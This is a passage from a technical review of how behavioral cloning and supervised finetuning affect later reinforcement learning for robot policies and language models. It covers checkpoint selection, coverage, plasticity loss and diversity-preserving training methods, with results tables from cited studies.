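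Two other tests did update the pretrained network. When RL trained the whole policy, the earlier checkpoint did better on four of five tasks. When the researchers finetuned π0.5 on a fixed set of new RoboCasa demonstrations, the earlier checkpoint scored higher on both pass@1 and pass@32 throughout. That finetuning used none of the checkpoint's own rollouts, so the advantage must come from the network itself. The network may have learned more readily from the new demonstrations, or it may have started with more of the skills needed in hard situations.

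Stopping imitation training even earlier is not always better. Sun and colleagues also applied RL to much earlier checkpoints, from epoch 100 or 200, on three tasks. These checkpoints had more coverage but lower pass@1. The low pass@1 could slow RL at first, and on some tasks these checkpoints overtook the others only after many more attempts. The best starting point depends on the task and on how much RL will follow.

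*From Prior to Pro* also found that intermediate checkpoints improved most. Later checkpoints gave less probability to actions that a learned value function rated as good, while very early ones made too many different kinds of mistakes.

### Fitting the demonstrations too closely

The robot policies saw the same 200 demonstrations hundreds of times, whereas the graph model saw new examples in every batch. Sun and colleagues found several signs that the policies overfitted, meaning that they learned details of those demonstrations that did not carry over to new ones.

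They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 Threading demonstrations, then compared the policies' actions on 600 other demonstrations, starting both from the same random noise. At first the actions became more similar, as expected if both policies were learning the task. Later they diverged, and each policy's actions moved closer to those in its own training set.

The overfitting appeared mainly in the last denoising steps, which make fine adjustments to a movement. Early in denoising, many demonstrated actions are compatible with the noisy action, so the network has to learn what they have in common. Near the end, only a few are compatible, and the network can learn to reproduce one of them. In these last steps, error on new demonstrations rose while error on the training set kept falling. The rise was generally larger in situations that resembled few of the demonstrations.

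The researchers then ran the policy from epoch 800 with the weights from epoch 200 for the last two of its ten denoising steps. This restored most of the earlier checkpoint's advantage in pass@10 and lowered pass@1. Using the earlier weights for any other pair of steps had little effect.

A smaller network did not prevent the decline. Denoising networks with 24 million to 1 billion parameters all reached their highest pass@10 around epochs 200 to 300 and fell to similar levels by epoch 800. Halving the learning rate and keeping it constant delayed the decline but also slowed the improvement in pass@1. With 500 demonstrations instead of 200, the loss of coverage was generally smaller and sometimes came later, which is consistent with the policies overfitting a small dataset.

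### Choosing a checkpoint without running the robot

Measuring pass@k takes thousands of attempts from identical starting positions, which is impractical on a real robot. Sun and colleagues propose a rule that needs only held-out demonstrations. In each recorded situation, the policy generates many actions, and the researchers sort them by distance from the demonstrator's action. The errors of the best samples indicate coverage, which is whether the policy can still produce something close to the demonstrator's action, and the errors of the worst samples indicate reliability.

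The rule takes several percentiles of the error and averages each one over the held-out situations. It then rescales the logarithm of each percentile so that the best checkpoint in the run gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The coverage score is the mean over percentiles below the median, and the reliability score is the mean over those above it. The rule picks the checkpoint whose worse score is lowest. For example, an early, a middle and a late checkpoint might have coverage scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.7 and reliability scores of 1, 0.3 and 0. Their worse scores would be 1, 0.3 and 0.7, so the rule would pick the middle one.

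On Threading, this rule selected epoch 350, as did a similar rule that used actual pass@k from the simulator. Selecting a checkpoint by only the closest of k samples picks one that is too early, because an early policy often produces one excellent action among many poor ones, and a robot needs good actions throughout a task.

The researchers also tried the rule on a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block, with a policy trained on 680 human demonstrations. They used the rule to select the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200. Over five attempts from each of 20 starting positions, that checkpoint beat the final one by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5. The test was small and compared the checkpoints without any RL.

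The rule measures distance from one recorded action, so in tasks with several good solutions it counts other actions as errors even when they work equally well.

### Adding generated demonstrations

Choosing a checkpoint can only find the best compromise within a training run. To improve that compromise, Sun and colleagues trained a second diffusion model to generate new camera images with matching actions, then trained the policy on equal parts real and generated data. Because the generator can also overfit, they sampled from five of its checkpoints, starting with the one where its actions first became closer to the training demonstrations than to held-out ones.

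With the generated data, pass@10 no longer declined late in training on the MimicGen tasks, and pass@1 was at least as high as before. The final checkpoint trained with this data was a much better starting point for RL than the final checkpoint trained without it, and it often matched or beat the checkpoint chosen by the rule. Posterior behavioral cloning, Wagenmaker and colleagues' method for widening a policy's range of actions, also kept pass@10 from declining but lowered pass@1 on some tasks.

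The largest effect was on a harder version of the three-piece assembly task, with 500 demonstrations. Generated data raised pass@10 from below 0.1 to about 0.8. RL then reached a success rate above 0.8, whereas RL starting from the ordinary policy stayed near zero. Since pass@1 also rose substantially before RL, this result doesn't separate the benefit of coverage from that of a more skilled starting policy.

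### A language model after 32 epochs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, ran a comparable experiment on EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems. They finetuned it on 100,000 worked math examples and compared the checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs. To let any harm from long training show fully, they kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay, which is commonly used to keep parameters from growing too large. Few developers would train this way, so the experiment is more like a stress test.

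| Checkpoint | Training loss | Token entropy | pass@1 on MATH-500 | Gap between pass@K and pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least SFT | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.184 would mean probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and an entropy of 0.024 would mean about 99.6% and 0.4%. After 32 epochs, the model almost always produced its most probable token.

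The last two columns add up to pass@K, which rose from 23.4% to 30.5% with moderate training and then fell to 27.0%. Pass@1 barely changed between epochs 2 and 32. The language model therefore lost coverage, as the robot policies did.

The researchers then gave both checkpoints the same GRPO training, with eight responses per prompt. The average score over math and general benchmarks rose from 9.1 to 17.0 for the model with 2 epochs of SFT, and from 10.0 to 14.9 for the model with 32 epochs.

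### Large gradients and small changes

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new training. Their main evidence is that the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients throughout RL, yet its parameters moved less and its reward improved less. Long SFT had also moved some parameters very far from their original values, and RL made only small changes by comparison. They think the model was in a region where small changes in the parameters change the loss sharply, which makes it hard to optimize.

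A network's parameters can move little even when its gradients are large, because the optimizer, a version of Adam, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Gradients that are ten times larger throughout training therefore do not produce larger steps. Movement depends mostly on whether successive gradients point the same way, since steps that keep changing direction cancel out. This could happen to a network in a sharply curved region, but also to one with too few informative rollouts, because each gradient would then depend on a few lucky successes. The measurement is therefore consistent with lost trainability, but lost coverage could also be the cause.

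The MATH-500 scores allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. RL raised the 2-epoch model from 15.2% to 25.7%, a gain of 10.5 points, or 69% of the gap between its pass@1 and pass@K. It raised the 32-epoch model from 15.8% to 22.0%, a gain of 6.2 points, or 55% of a smaller gap. If RL had also closed 69% of the second model's gap, the gain would have been 7.7 points. The smaller gap therefore accounts for about 2.8 of the 4.3 points of lost improvement, and RL closing a smaller share of it accounts for the other 1.5. This split is tentative, since it comes from one benchmark and RL can also raise pass@K, but it suggests that lost coverage could explain much of what the researchers attribute to plasticity.

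The language model experiment changes the learner and the source of its rollouts at the same time. A cleaner test would train both checkpoints on the same scored responses, written by a third model, so that any difference in how much they improved could not come from their own rollouts. The robot experiments hold the learner fixed and change only the checkpoint that supplies the rollouts or actions. They show that lost coverage alone can reduce later improvement.

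Language models do lose plasticity in other settings. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this loss in GPT-style models trained on ordinary text, including some trained on a fixed mix of languages. It set in later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The authors expect it to affect standard models eventually. Their experiments involved long training on text, so they don't show how much plasticity a model would lose during a few epochs of SFT before RL.

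### Merging with the base model and resetting neurons

Liu and colleagues propose a repair that they apply after SFT and before RL. It has two steps:

1. They average the parameters of the heavily trained model with those of the base model, giving each half the weight. This halves the distance that SFT moved every parameter.
2. They look for the neurons most responsible for the model's overconfidence. On a set of example responses, they find the tokens where entropy differs most between the heavily trained model and the base model. For each of these tokens, they estimate how much every neuron raises the score of the token that actually follows, and reset the top 1% of neurons to their values in the base model.

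The tokens selected in the second step were mostly logical connectives, not facts or calculations. The policy's confidence in these words matters because they often determine which line of reasoning comes next.

The repair cut the model's average score from 10.0 to 5.4, but RL then raised it to 17.5, compared with 14.9 without the repair. Merging alone accounted for most of the improvement, with a score of 17.0 after RL. Resetting more neurons (4% per token) lowered the final score to 15.6.

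The repaired model also scored slightly higher than the model with only 2 epochs of SFT, which reached 17.0. That lead came entirely from the general benchmarks, where the repaired model averaged 15.3 against 14.1. On math it was slightly behind, at 19.7 against 20.0. When the researchers applied the same repair to the 2-epoch model, its general average rose to 16.3 and its math average fell to 18.9. Part of the repair's benefit thus seems to come from recovering the base model's broader abilities, which would help even without severe overtraining.

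The success of merging and resetting shows that the damage was reversible, provided the developers still had the base model. But both methods change what the model writes as well as how it responds to updates, so it remains unclear which of these was limiting RL.

Results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were less clear. The researchers trained it to use tools in simulated customer service conversations. After RL, the heavily trained version succeeded on 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one. With the repair, the heavily trained version reached 77.0%. On airline tasks, which were not part of the training, the heavily trained version did best at 19.9%, followed by the repaired version at 17.5% and the moderately trained one at 16.1%.

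### High scores before RL

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and measuring them on seven math benchmarks before and after GRPO. Training Mistral-NeMo-12B on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two raised its score before RL but visibly lowered its score after RL. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

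Too little repetition also hurt performance. In most of their experiments, training for one epoch on a set of unique examples gave worse results than training for two epochs on half as many, both before and after RL. The best number of epochs for RL therefore appears to be more than one but fewer than the number that gives the highest SFT score.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: pass@64 and the model's loss on held-out SFT examples, which eventually rises when a model overfits. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the order each measure predicts and the actual order after RL, where 1 means the orders are identical.

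| Models compared | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, different amounts of SFT | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, different amounts of SFT | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B, different SFT datasets | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, different SFT datasets | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is a useful guide only when comparing models trained on the same data, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Loss was a poor guide in the graph experiment, but that model had no repeated examples to overfit. Here, overfitting raises held-out loss at about the same time as it reduces how much RL can improve the model.

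Each of these correlations comes from only 10 to 17 models, and all the tasks were mathematical. The strong results for pass@64 are what one would expect if coverage limits RL. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the networks also became harder to train.

Other work reports the same mismatch. *PriFT* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with DFT, a variant that gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely. The DFT model was better before RL but gained less from it, especially on pass@16. *SignalReasoner* (2026), a small model for signal-processing math, performed noticeably worse when RL started from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one. The paper attributes this to reduced entropy but does not isolate it as the cause. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that thorough SFT helps when it is the last stage of training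 but may be undesirable when RL follows.

However, longer imitation training sometimes leads to a better result after RL. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) started RL from checkpoints after one, two and three epochs of SFT on solutions from strong teacher models. After 30 steps of RL, the three models scored 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7% on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. But three epochs is far fewer than 32, and RL contributed little, raising the score only from 46.7% to 48.5% in the main run from the third checkpoint. When RL adds this little, the checkpoint with the best starting score will probably also have the best final score.

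## Can training on demonstrations be changed to leave more room for improvement?

Developers can pick an earlier checkpoint or merge the policy with its base model, but both remedies come after ordinary imitation training. Several research groups have changed the training itself so that the policy keeps trying actions that the demonstrations neither show nor rule out. A policy that tries more things usually makes more mistakes, so Wagenmaker and colleagues look for one that covers the demonstrator's actions and still performs about as well as an ordinary clone before finetuning.

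### The cost of uniform random actions

The simplest change is to add occasional random actions. With probability 1 − α the policy does what the clone would do, and with probability α it picks uniformly among all A possible actions. Every action then has a probability of at least α/A.

Such a policy also acts at random in states where only one action is safe. Suppose a task has 100 steps with three possible actions each, and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. A random action is wrong two times out of three, so a perfect clone keeps a 99% success rate only if 100 × α × 2/3 ≤ 0.01, or α ≤ 0.00015. At that limit, the policy tries an action the clone never takes with probability α/3 = 0.00005, or about once in 20,000 visits to a state.

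Proposition 3 in the paper proves this. In half the episodes of its example task, the policy must take the demonstrator's action at every step or earn nothing. The other episodes start in one of many states, some of them very rare, where the demonstrator takes each of two actions half the time. With a probability of at least 9%, one of the rare states appears in only one recording, so the recordings include only one of the two actions the demonstrator takes there. If the policy's expected reward must be no more than ε below the demonstrator's, then α can be at most 32ε and demonstrator action coverage, γ, can be at most 64ε/A.

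More demonstrations make the trade-off worse. The bound on the clone's own shortfall shrinks like H²S log T / T, where T is the number of demonstrations, so a noisy policy held to the same bound must use less noise as T grows. With ten times as many demonstrations, the noisy policy needs nearly ten times as many samples to find an action the clone missed.

The theorem describes a worst case, and its constants are loose. With two actions, it doesn't constrain γ unless ε is below about 0.03. The proposition shows that uniform noise is an inefficient way to gain coverage, but the lost coverage in its example would hardly matter, because leaving out the missing action lowers expected reward by only on the order of ε/T.

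### Adding variety where demonstrations are scarce

Wagenmaker and colleagues' alternative, posterior behavioral cloning, adds randomness only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain. It starts from the assumption that every possible set of action probabilities is equally likely, updates this assumption on the recordings with Bayes' rule, and averages over the demonstrators that remain plausible. For a state s that appears in the recordings, the result is

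π_post(a | s) = (T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

where T(s) is the number of recorded visits to s and T(s, a) is the number of those visits in which the demonstrator took action a. The formula amounts to adding one imaginary recording of every action. In states without recordings, all actions are equally likely.

The final policy mixes this posterior policy with the ordinary clone, giving the posterior a weight of α = 1/max(A, H, log(HT)). For one decision with three actions and ten recordings, α is 1/3. If all ten recordings show the operator pushing the can, the posterior gives pushing a probability of 11/13 and each of the two grips 1/13. After mixing, pushing has a probability of about 0.949 and each grip about 0.026, or one try in 39. (The theorem also uses a little extra smoothing, which these figures leave out.)

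| Recordings, all of a push | Posterior probability of each grip | Each grip after mixing at α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 in 12 |
| 10 | 1/13 | 1 in 39 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,003 | about 1 in 3,000 |

In the earlier proof, a clone trained only on pushes could never find out which grip worked. But with ten recordings, 100 rollouts of the mixed policy have a 93% chance of including the working grip at least once.

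The added randomness lowers the expected score only slightly because it is strongest in states the policy seldom reaches. Suppose the demonstrator is in a certain state at a certain step with probability w. About wT recordings then pass through it, and the posterior moves roughly A/(wT) of the probability away from the actions they show. Multiplying by w, the probability of reaching that state at that step, gives A/T whether the state is common or rare. The mixing weight reduces this to at most 1/T. Each deviation can lose up to H points, and there are S states at each of H steps, so the total expected loss is about H²S/T, no more than the clone's own bound.

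Theorem 1 shows that the mixed policy has the same performance guarantee as the clone, up to a constant factor. For actions the demonstrator takes rarely, the mixed policy's coverage γ is about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms. For more common actions, the coverage guarantee can be weaker by a further factor of A. The number of extra samples therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of demonstrations, whereas it grows almost linearly under uniform noise.

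According to Theorem 2, no method can do much better. The difficulty arises with a group of demonstrators who nearly always take the same good action, but who each have a different bad habit that appears with probability 1/(2T). About 61% of the time, the habit is missing from all T recordings. To cover it, a learner must spread probability over all A − 1 candidate actions, and the total must stay small or performance suffers. So γ cannot exceed roughly log T / A for any method that matches the clone's guarantee. Posterior behavioral cloning comes close to this limit if episodes have no more steps than there are actions.

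### From counting actions to moving a robot arm

A robot's actions are continuous movements, and it almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so counting does not work. Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with additional networks instead:

1. They train several networks to predict the demonstrator's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. In every recorded state, they measure how much the networks' predictions differ.
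3. They train the policy in the usual way, but add random noise to each recorded action. The noise is larger in states where the networks disagree more, and each training batch gets fresh noise.

All of this is ordinary supervised training. The researchers justify it using a simple case in which the demonstrator's actions follow a bell curve with a known variance σ² around an unknown mean. If the variance of the mean starts at 1, it falls to σ²/(σ² + T) after T demonstrations. With σ² = 1, that is 0.5 after one demonstration and 0.01 after 99. The researchers prove that networks trained on suitably perturbed copies of the data reproduce this uncertainty exactly. In their experiments, resampling the data usually worked better than perturbing it.

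The practical method can vary the demonstrator's movement, but unlike the counting formula in the theorem, it can't propose an entirely different one. If all ten recordings show the same push, every resample contains only that push, so the networks will largely agree and the noise will produce slightly different pushes. Given the same recordings, the counting formula would have tried both grips.

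### How much finetuning improved

In the largest test, a single policy learned 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero collection, with 25 demonstrations per task. The researchers then collected rollouts, trained a value function on them, and used best-of-N sampling with N = 32. They compared ordinary behavioral cloning with posterior behavioral cloning and with a version that added the same amount of noise in every state, at the best noise level they found.

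| Pretraining | Success before finetuning | With 1,000 rollouts | With 2,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Uniform noise | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioral cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies performed almost equally well before finetuning, so the gap must come from how much finetuning could improve them. Uniform noise did much better than the theory might suggest. It lost only about one point before finetuning and achieved roughly 40% of the posterior method's advantage.

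The benefit was less consistent on three single tasks from another collection, Robomimic. With 2,000 rollouts, posterior behavioral cloning led the ordinary clone by 13 points on Lift and by 84.5% to 76.9% on Can. On Square it led by 56.8% to 54.4%, which is within the margin of error. With 1,000 rollouts, uniform noise was slightly ahead on Can, at 77.9% against 75.0%.

The Can and Square policies in this test were each trained on 300 demonstrations, and the method should help less as data accumulate. Wagenmaker and colleagues checked this on Square with DSRL, an RL method that leaves a diffusion policy unchanged and trains a second policy to choose its starting noise. Posterior behavioral cloning improved much more than the ordinary clone when there were few demonstrations, but there was no difference with 50. The researchers limited the number of demonstrations in their simulated experiments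 to leave room for RL to improve the policies, so these results apply when data are scarce.

They also trained a real robot arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. Finetuning used 100 rollouts for that task and another 100 for picking up a banana, which the demonstrations did not include.

| Task | Ordinary clone, before and after | Posterior method, before and after |
|---|---|---|
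| Put corn in pot | 3/20, then 5/20 | 7/20, then 13/20 |
| Pick up banana | 2/20, then 10/20 | 4/20, then 16/20 |

Each condition had only 20 trials, so the difference on the banana task could plausibly be due to chance, though the difference between 13 successes and 5 is less likely to be. For each method, the researchers tried several values of N and several lengths of value-function training and reported the best result, so all the final numbers are somewhat optimistic.

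The improvement seems to come mainly from having more actions to choose from. In the Lift experiment that swapped the two policies' roles, success exceeded 80% whenever the more varied policy proposed the actions, regardless of which policy had collected the rollouts. But too much noise lowered success both before and after finetuning.

### Noise on what the policy sees

*TMRL* objects to adding noise to actions because the noise at each moment is independent of the noise at the next, so the robot jitters instead of trying a different approach. Over 100 steps, for example, independent nudges of 1 cm mostly cancel out and typically move the arm only about 10 cm off its path. To reach for another object, the arm would need many nudges in the same direction.

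Context-smoothed pretraining adds noise to the policy's inputs, such as camera images, positions or instructions. The noise ranges from none to total during training, and the policy receives the noise level as an additional input. Without noise, it behaves like an ordinary behavior-cloned policy. At the highest level, the noisy inputs carry no information, so the policy draws from all the movements in the demonstrations, whatever the situation. At levels in between, it cannot distinguish similar situations, so in one situation it can produce movements demonstrated in another.

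During RL, the pretrained policy stays fixed. A second policy chooses the level of input noise at every step, along with the starting noise for the diffusion process, so it can explore widely early in an attempt and act precisely near the end. In one attempt with a real robot arm, the task was to put a sausage in a pot, but the pretrained policy reached for a carrot by default. The second policy used heavy input noise until the arm had picked up the sausage, and less after that.

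A theorem describes how much two situations come to share. If c and c′ are two inputs, σ is the noise level and w is standard random noise, the action distributions overlap by at least

1 − E‖w‖ · ‖c − c′‖ / σ

where an overlap of 1 means that they are identical. For inputs that consist of a single number, E‖w‖ is about 0.8. Two inputs that are 0.5 apart then overlap by at least 60% at σ = 1 and 80% at σ = 2. The guarantee is much weaker for realistic inputs, because E‖w‖ grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. It is about 32 for an input of 1,000 numbers, so the noise would have to be more than 32 times the distance between the inputs before the bound promised anything.

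Overlap also helps only if the demonstrations of the other situation include a useful action. Suppose an operator is recorded gripping cans that stand in the open, but never one wedged against a wall. With a blurred view, the policy may try that grip on the wedged can. If the operator only pushed cans in the recordings, the policy has no grip to copy.

The experiments used tasks that the demonstrations did not cover. One task was to move a cube from starting positions that did not appear in the demonstrations. Before any RL, ordinary cloning and posterior behavioral cloning never succeeded, no matter how many attempts they were given, while the context-smoothed policy sometimes did. *TMRL* reports close to 100% success on this task after RL, about three times the rate of the best competing method, and a 14% lead in a large maze. Posterior behavioral cloning finetuned with DSRL performed about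 as well as an ordinary clone finetuned the same way.

The method also worked with π0, a large pretrained robot model, where it added noise to the model's internal representation of images and instructions. On three real tasks, it reached near-perfect success in under an hour of robot time, whereas DSRL on an ordinary clone stayed near zero. In another test, a simulated robot hand that had learned to grasp three can-shaped objects had to grasp a marker, and the method's final success rate was 2.5 times DSRL's. On an easy simulated task, however, an older RL method that simply combined the demonstrations with its own experience also reached 100%.

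These results do not settle which kind of noise is better. The researchers did not run posterior behavioral cloning on the real robots, and their simulated comparison tested behavior in unfamiliar situations. Wagenmaker and colleagues mostly finetuned on the same tasks they had demonstrated, where the policy may be missing small variations around the recorded movement. *TMRL* also warns that borrowed movements can be unsafe and that the method still needs too many attempts for many practical tasks.

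### Varied solutions for language models

Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their approach would help language models, and their counting formula works poorly with a large vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and ten recordings all show the same one, the posterior gives that token a probability of 11/100,010, or about 0.01%, and spreads the rest over tokens that mostly make no sense. Mixing at α = 1/A would keep the clone's behavior nearly unchanged, but each unseen token would have a probability of about one in ten billion. Using the approach with a language model would require some guide to which alternatives are plausible.

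One such guide is a collection of different correct solutions. Developers can usually generate and check far more solutions than they want to train on, so they must select some. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether it matters how much the selected solutions differ. They used simple rules to label the steps in each solution, such as splitting a problem into cases, and to convert the frequency and order of those steps into a list of numbers. To build a diverse set, they grouped similar solutions and, within each group, repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen. The comparison set contained solutions that closely resembled one another.

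In the cleanest test, a single model wrote all the candidate solutions. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on a diverse set of solutions and another on an equally large set of similar ones, then gave both copies the same GRPO training. At all three dataset sizes, the copy trained on diverse solutions had a higher pass@8, by 3.4 to 6.2 points on average over ten math benchmarks.

The difference was larger on logic puzzles. For OLMo3-7B, training on diverse solutions raised pass@8 by 16.9 points on puzzle types absent from SFT, even though both versions later practiced those types during RL. Across all 5,682 test questions, the diverse version alone solved 1,133, while the other version alone solved only 53.

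These comparisons overstate what a developer would gain, because nobody would deliberately select near-identical solutions. The average score after RL was 1.2% to 10.8% higher in relative terms than with random selection and several other selection methods, or 0.6 to 5.4 points for a model that scores 50. The method took only three hours on ordinary processors to select from about two million solutions, while competing methods needed 64 to 232 hours of GPU time.

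Zhang and colleagues suggest that diverse solutions give RL more prompts on which some attempts succeed and others fail, which GRPO needs to learn. Before RL, attempts had mixed results on 54.7% of prompts for the diverse version, 46.9% for the similar version and 51.6% for the base model. These figures fit the explanation but give it little support, because the test had only 64 prompts and the percentages correspond to 35, 30 and 33 of them.

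Diversity did not always help. On one puzzle benchmark, the diverse version reached a pass@4 of 1.75%, compared with 6.00% for the similar version. Scores for following instructions also fell slightly in two comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run per condition.

Another way to add variety is to train on solutions from several models. Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@64 on held-out puzzles was about 18 points higher after training on solutions from twelve models than after training on the same number of solutions from one. This is weaker evidence that diversity itself helps, because the twelve models' solutions also differ from the single model's in quality and style.

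### Losses that keep alternatives alive

Developers can also keep the data and change the training loss. An obvious way is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning While Staying Curious* that this did not reliably help. A small bonus had almost no effect, a large one made entropy grow out of control and destabilized training, and an intermediate one raised entropy without improving pass@32. The bonus pulls every token's distribution toward uniform, so it has much the same weakness as uniform random actions. It makes the model less certain of words such as "wait", where variety is useful, but also of names and numbers.

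CurioSFT uses the model's own predictions to guide which alternative tokens should gain probability. During SFT, a slowly updated copy of the model serves as a teacher, with its temperature set above 1 to spread probability more evenly. An extra loss term pulls the model toward this softer distribution. At a temperature of 1.5, the highest the method allows, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. The ranking doesn't change, and very unlikely tokens remain very unlikely. The temperature varies by position, with the aim of raising entropy more where it is already high. The target increase is about 0.47 where the teacher's entropy is 2.5, but only 0.05 where it is 0.1.

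For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average math accuracy after RL was 58.7% with CurioSFT and 53.7% with ordinary SFT. Half of this five-point lead was already there before RL, so only the other half can reflect greater improvement during RL. More entropy did not always lead to higher accuracy. GEM, another loss that preserves diversity, left the model with more entropy than CurioSFT did, but accuracy after RL was lower, at 56.2%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the base model's existing knowledge. The teacher is made from the model itself, so it cannot introduce an approach that is entirely new to the model.

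*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) uses a simpler term. For a demonstrated token with probability p, it adds (p − ½)² to the usual loss of −log p. At p = 0.9, this reduces the slope pushing the probability up from 1.11 to 0.31. At p = 1 the two slopes cancel, so the last bit of certainty no longer lowers the loss. The term applies only where the model's two most likely tokens together have a comparatively low probability, which suggests that there is a real choice between tokens.

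SED-SFT made models slightly worse than ordinary SFT did before RL, but better afterward. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average accuracy was 0.2 points lower before RL and 2.1 points higher after it. The benefit depended heavily on how many tokens received the extra term. The best setting applied it to 30% of tokens and scored 37.7% after RL, against 35.7% for ordinary SFT. Applying it to 20% or 50% gave almost no gain, and applying it to 80% lowered the score to 34.2%.

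*PriFT* weights each token in the SFT loss according to how probable it was under the pretrained model. DFT uses the current model's probabilities instead, which creates a feedback loop in which likely tokens get more weight and so become even more likely. PriFT breaks this loop by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. That change alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@16 after SFT from 53.9% to 68.6%. A second version, PriFT-mass, drops the weights and trains only on tokens that rank high enough among the alternatives. For example, if the pretrained probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it keeps the first two tokens and ignores the third.

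PriFT protects what the base model could already do, but the model learns less from surprising demonstrations. Under the probability weighting, a token that the base model gave a probability of 0.001 gets 1/900 of the weight of one it gave 0.9. If a demonstration contains a step that the base model is missing, that step therefore has little effect on training. *PriFT* describes tasks with weak support in the pretrained model as an open problem.

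### Comparing the size of the effects

The three losses relate differently to RL. The table gives the difference in average accuracy on math benchmarks between each method and ordinary SFT, in percentage points.

| Method | Model | Difference before RL | Difference after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurioSFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| CurioSFT | Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.6 | +2.3 |
| CurioSFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.5 | +2.0 |
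| SED-SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| SED-SFT | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| PriFT-mass | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +14.9 | +6.7 |
| PriFT-mass | Qwen3-8B-Base | +16.0 | +5.0 |

If a method leaves more room for improvement, its lead should grow during RL. The leads of CurioSFT and SED-SFT do grow, by between 0.7 and 2.5 points. PriFT-mass has by far the largest lead before RL, but that lead shrinks by more than half during RL, so its advantage comes from a better starting point. After RL, its coverage, measured by pass@16, was higher than ordinary SFT's on the smaller model (67.2% versus 61.6%) but lower on Qwen3-8B-Base (67.6% versus 70.2%).

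The methods rank differently in different experiments. After RL, GEM scored 2.5 points higher than ordinary SFT in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but 0.5 and 3.0 points lower on the two models in the SED-SFT experiments. The two sets of experiments used different models, data and RL training, and differences of one or two points between methods may depend on these choices as much as on the loss.

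Posterior behavioral cloning's 27-point lead on the Libero tasks is far larger than any of these. The comparison is rough, but there are reasons to expect a larger effect on Libero. The robot policy learned each task from 25 demonstrations, and best-of-N sampling could only choose among actions sampled from that policy. The language models had been trained on vast amounts of text before SFT, so they could already produce many different responses, and RL could change their parameters.

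The largest language model that went through both SFT and RL in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues included it when they compared training on solutions from several models with training on the same number of solutions from one model. On 300 difficult math problems, the more varied solutions raised pass@64 from 21.7% to 33.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.3 percentage points, or four problems, for the 14-billion-parameter model.

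## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond what their base model can do?

Pretraining covers so much text that a base model already has some chance of producing nearly every useful step in a solution. RL might then only make the model's existing successes more frequent. Researchers call this sharpening. Pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises, but pass@k, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, stays level or falls when k is large. If pass@k at large k also rises, the model is solving problems it used to fail even with many attempts, which researchers call expansion. Experiments have found both sharpening and expansion.

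### Base models overtake with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, giving both versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. RL started directly from the pretrained model, without SFT. The RL-trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but on every benchmark the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

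The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

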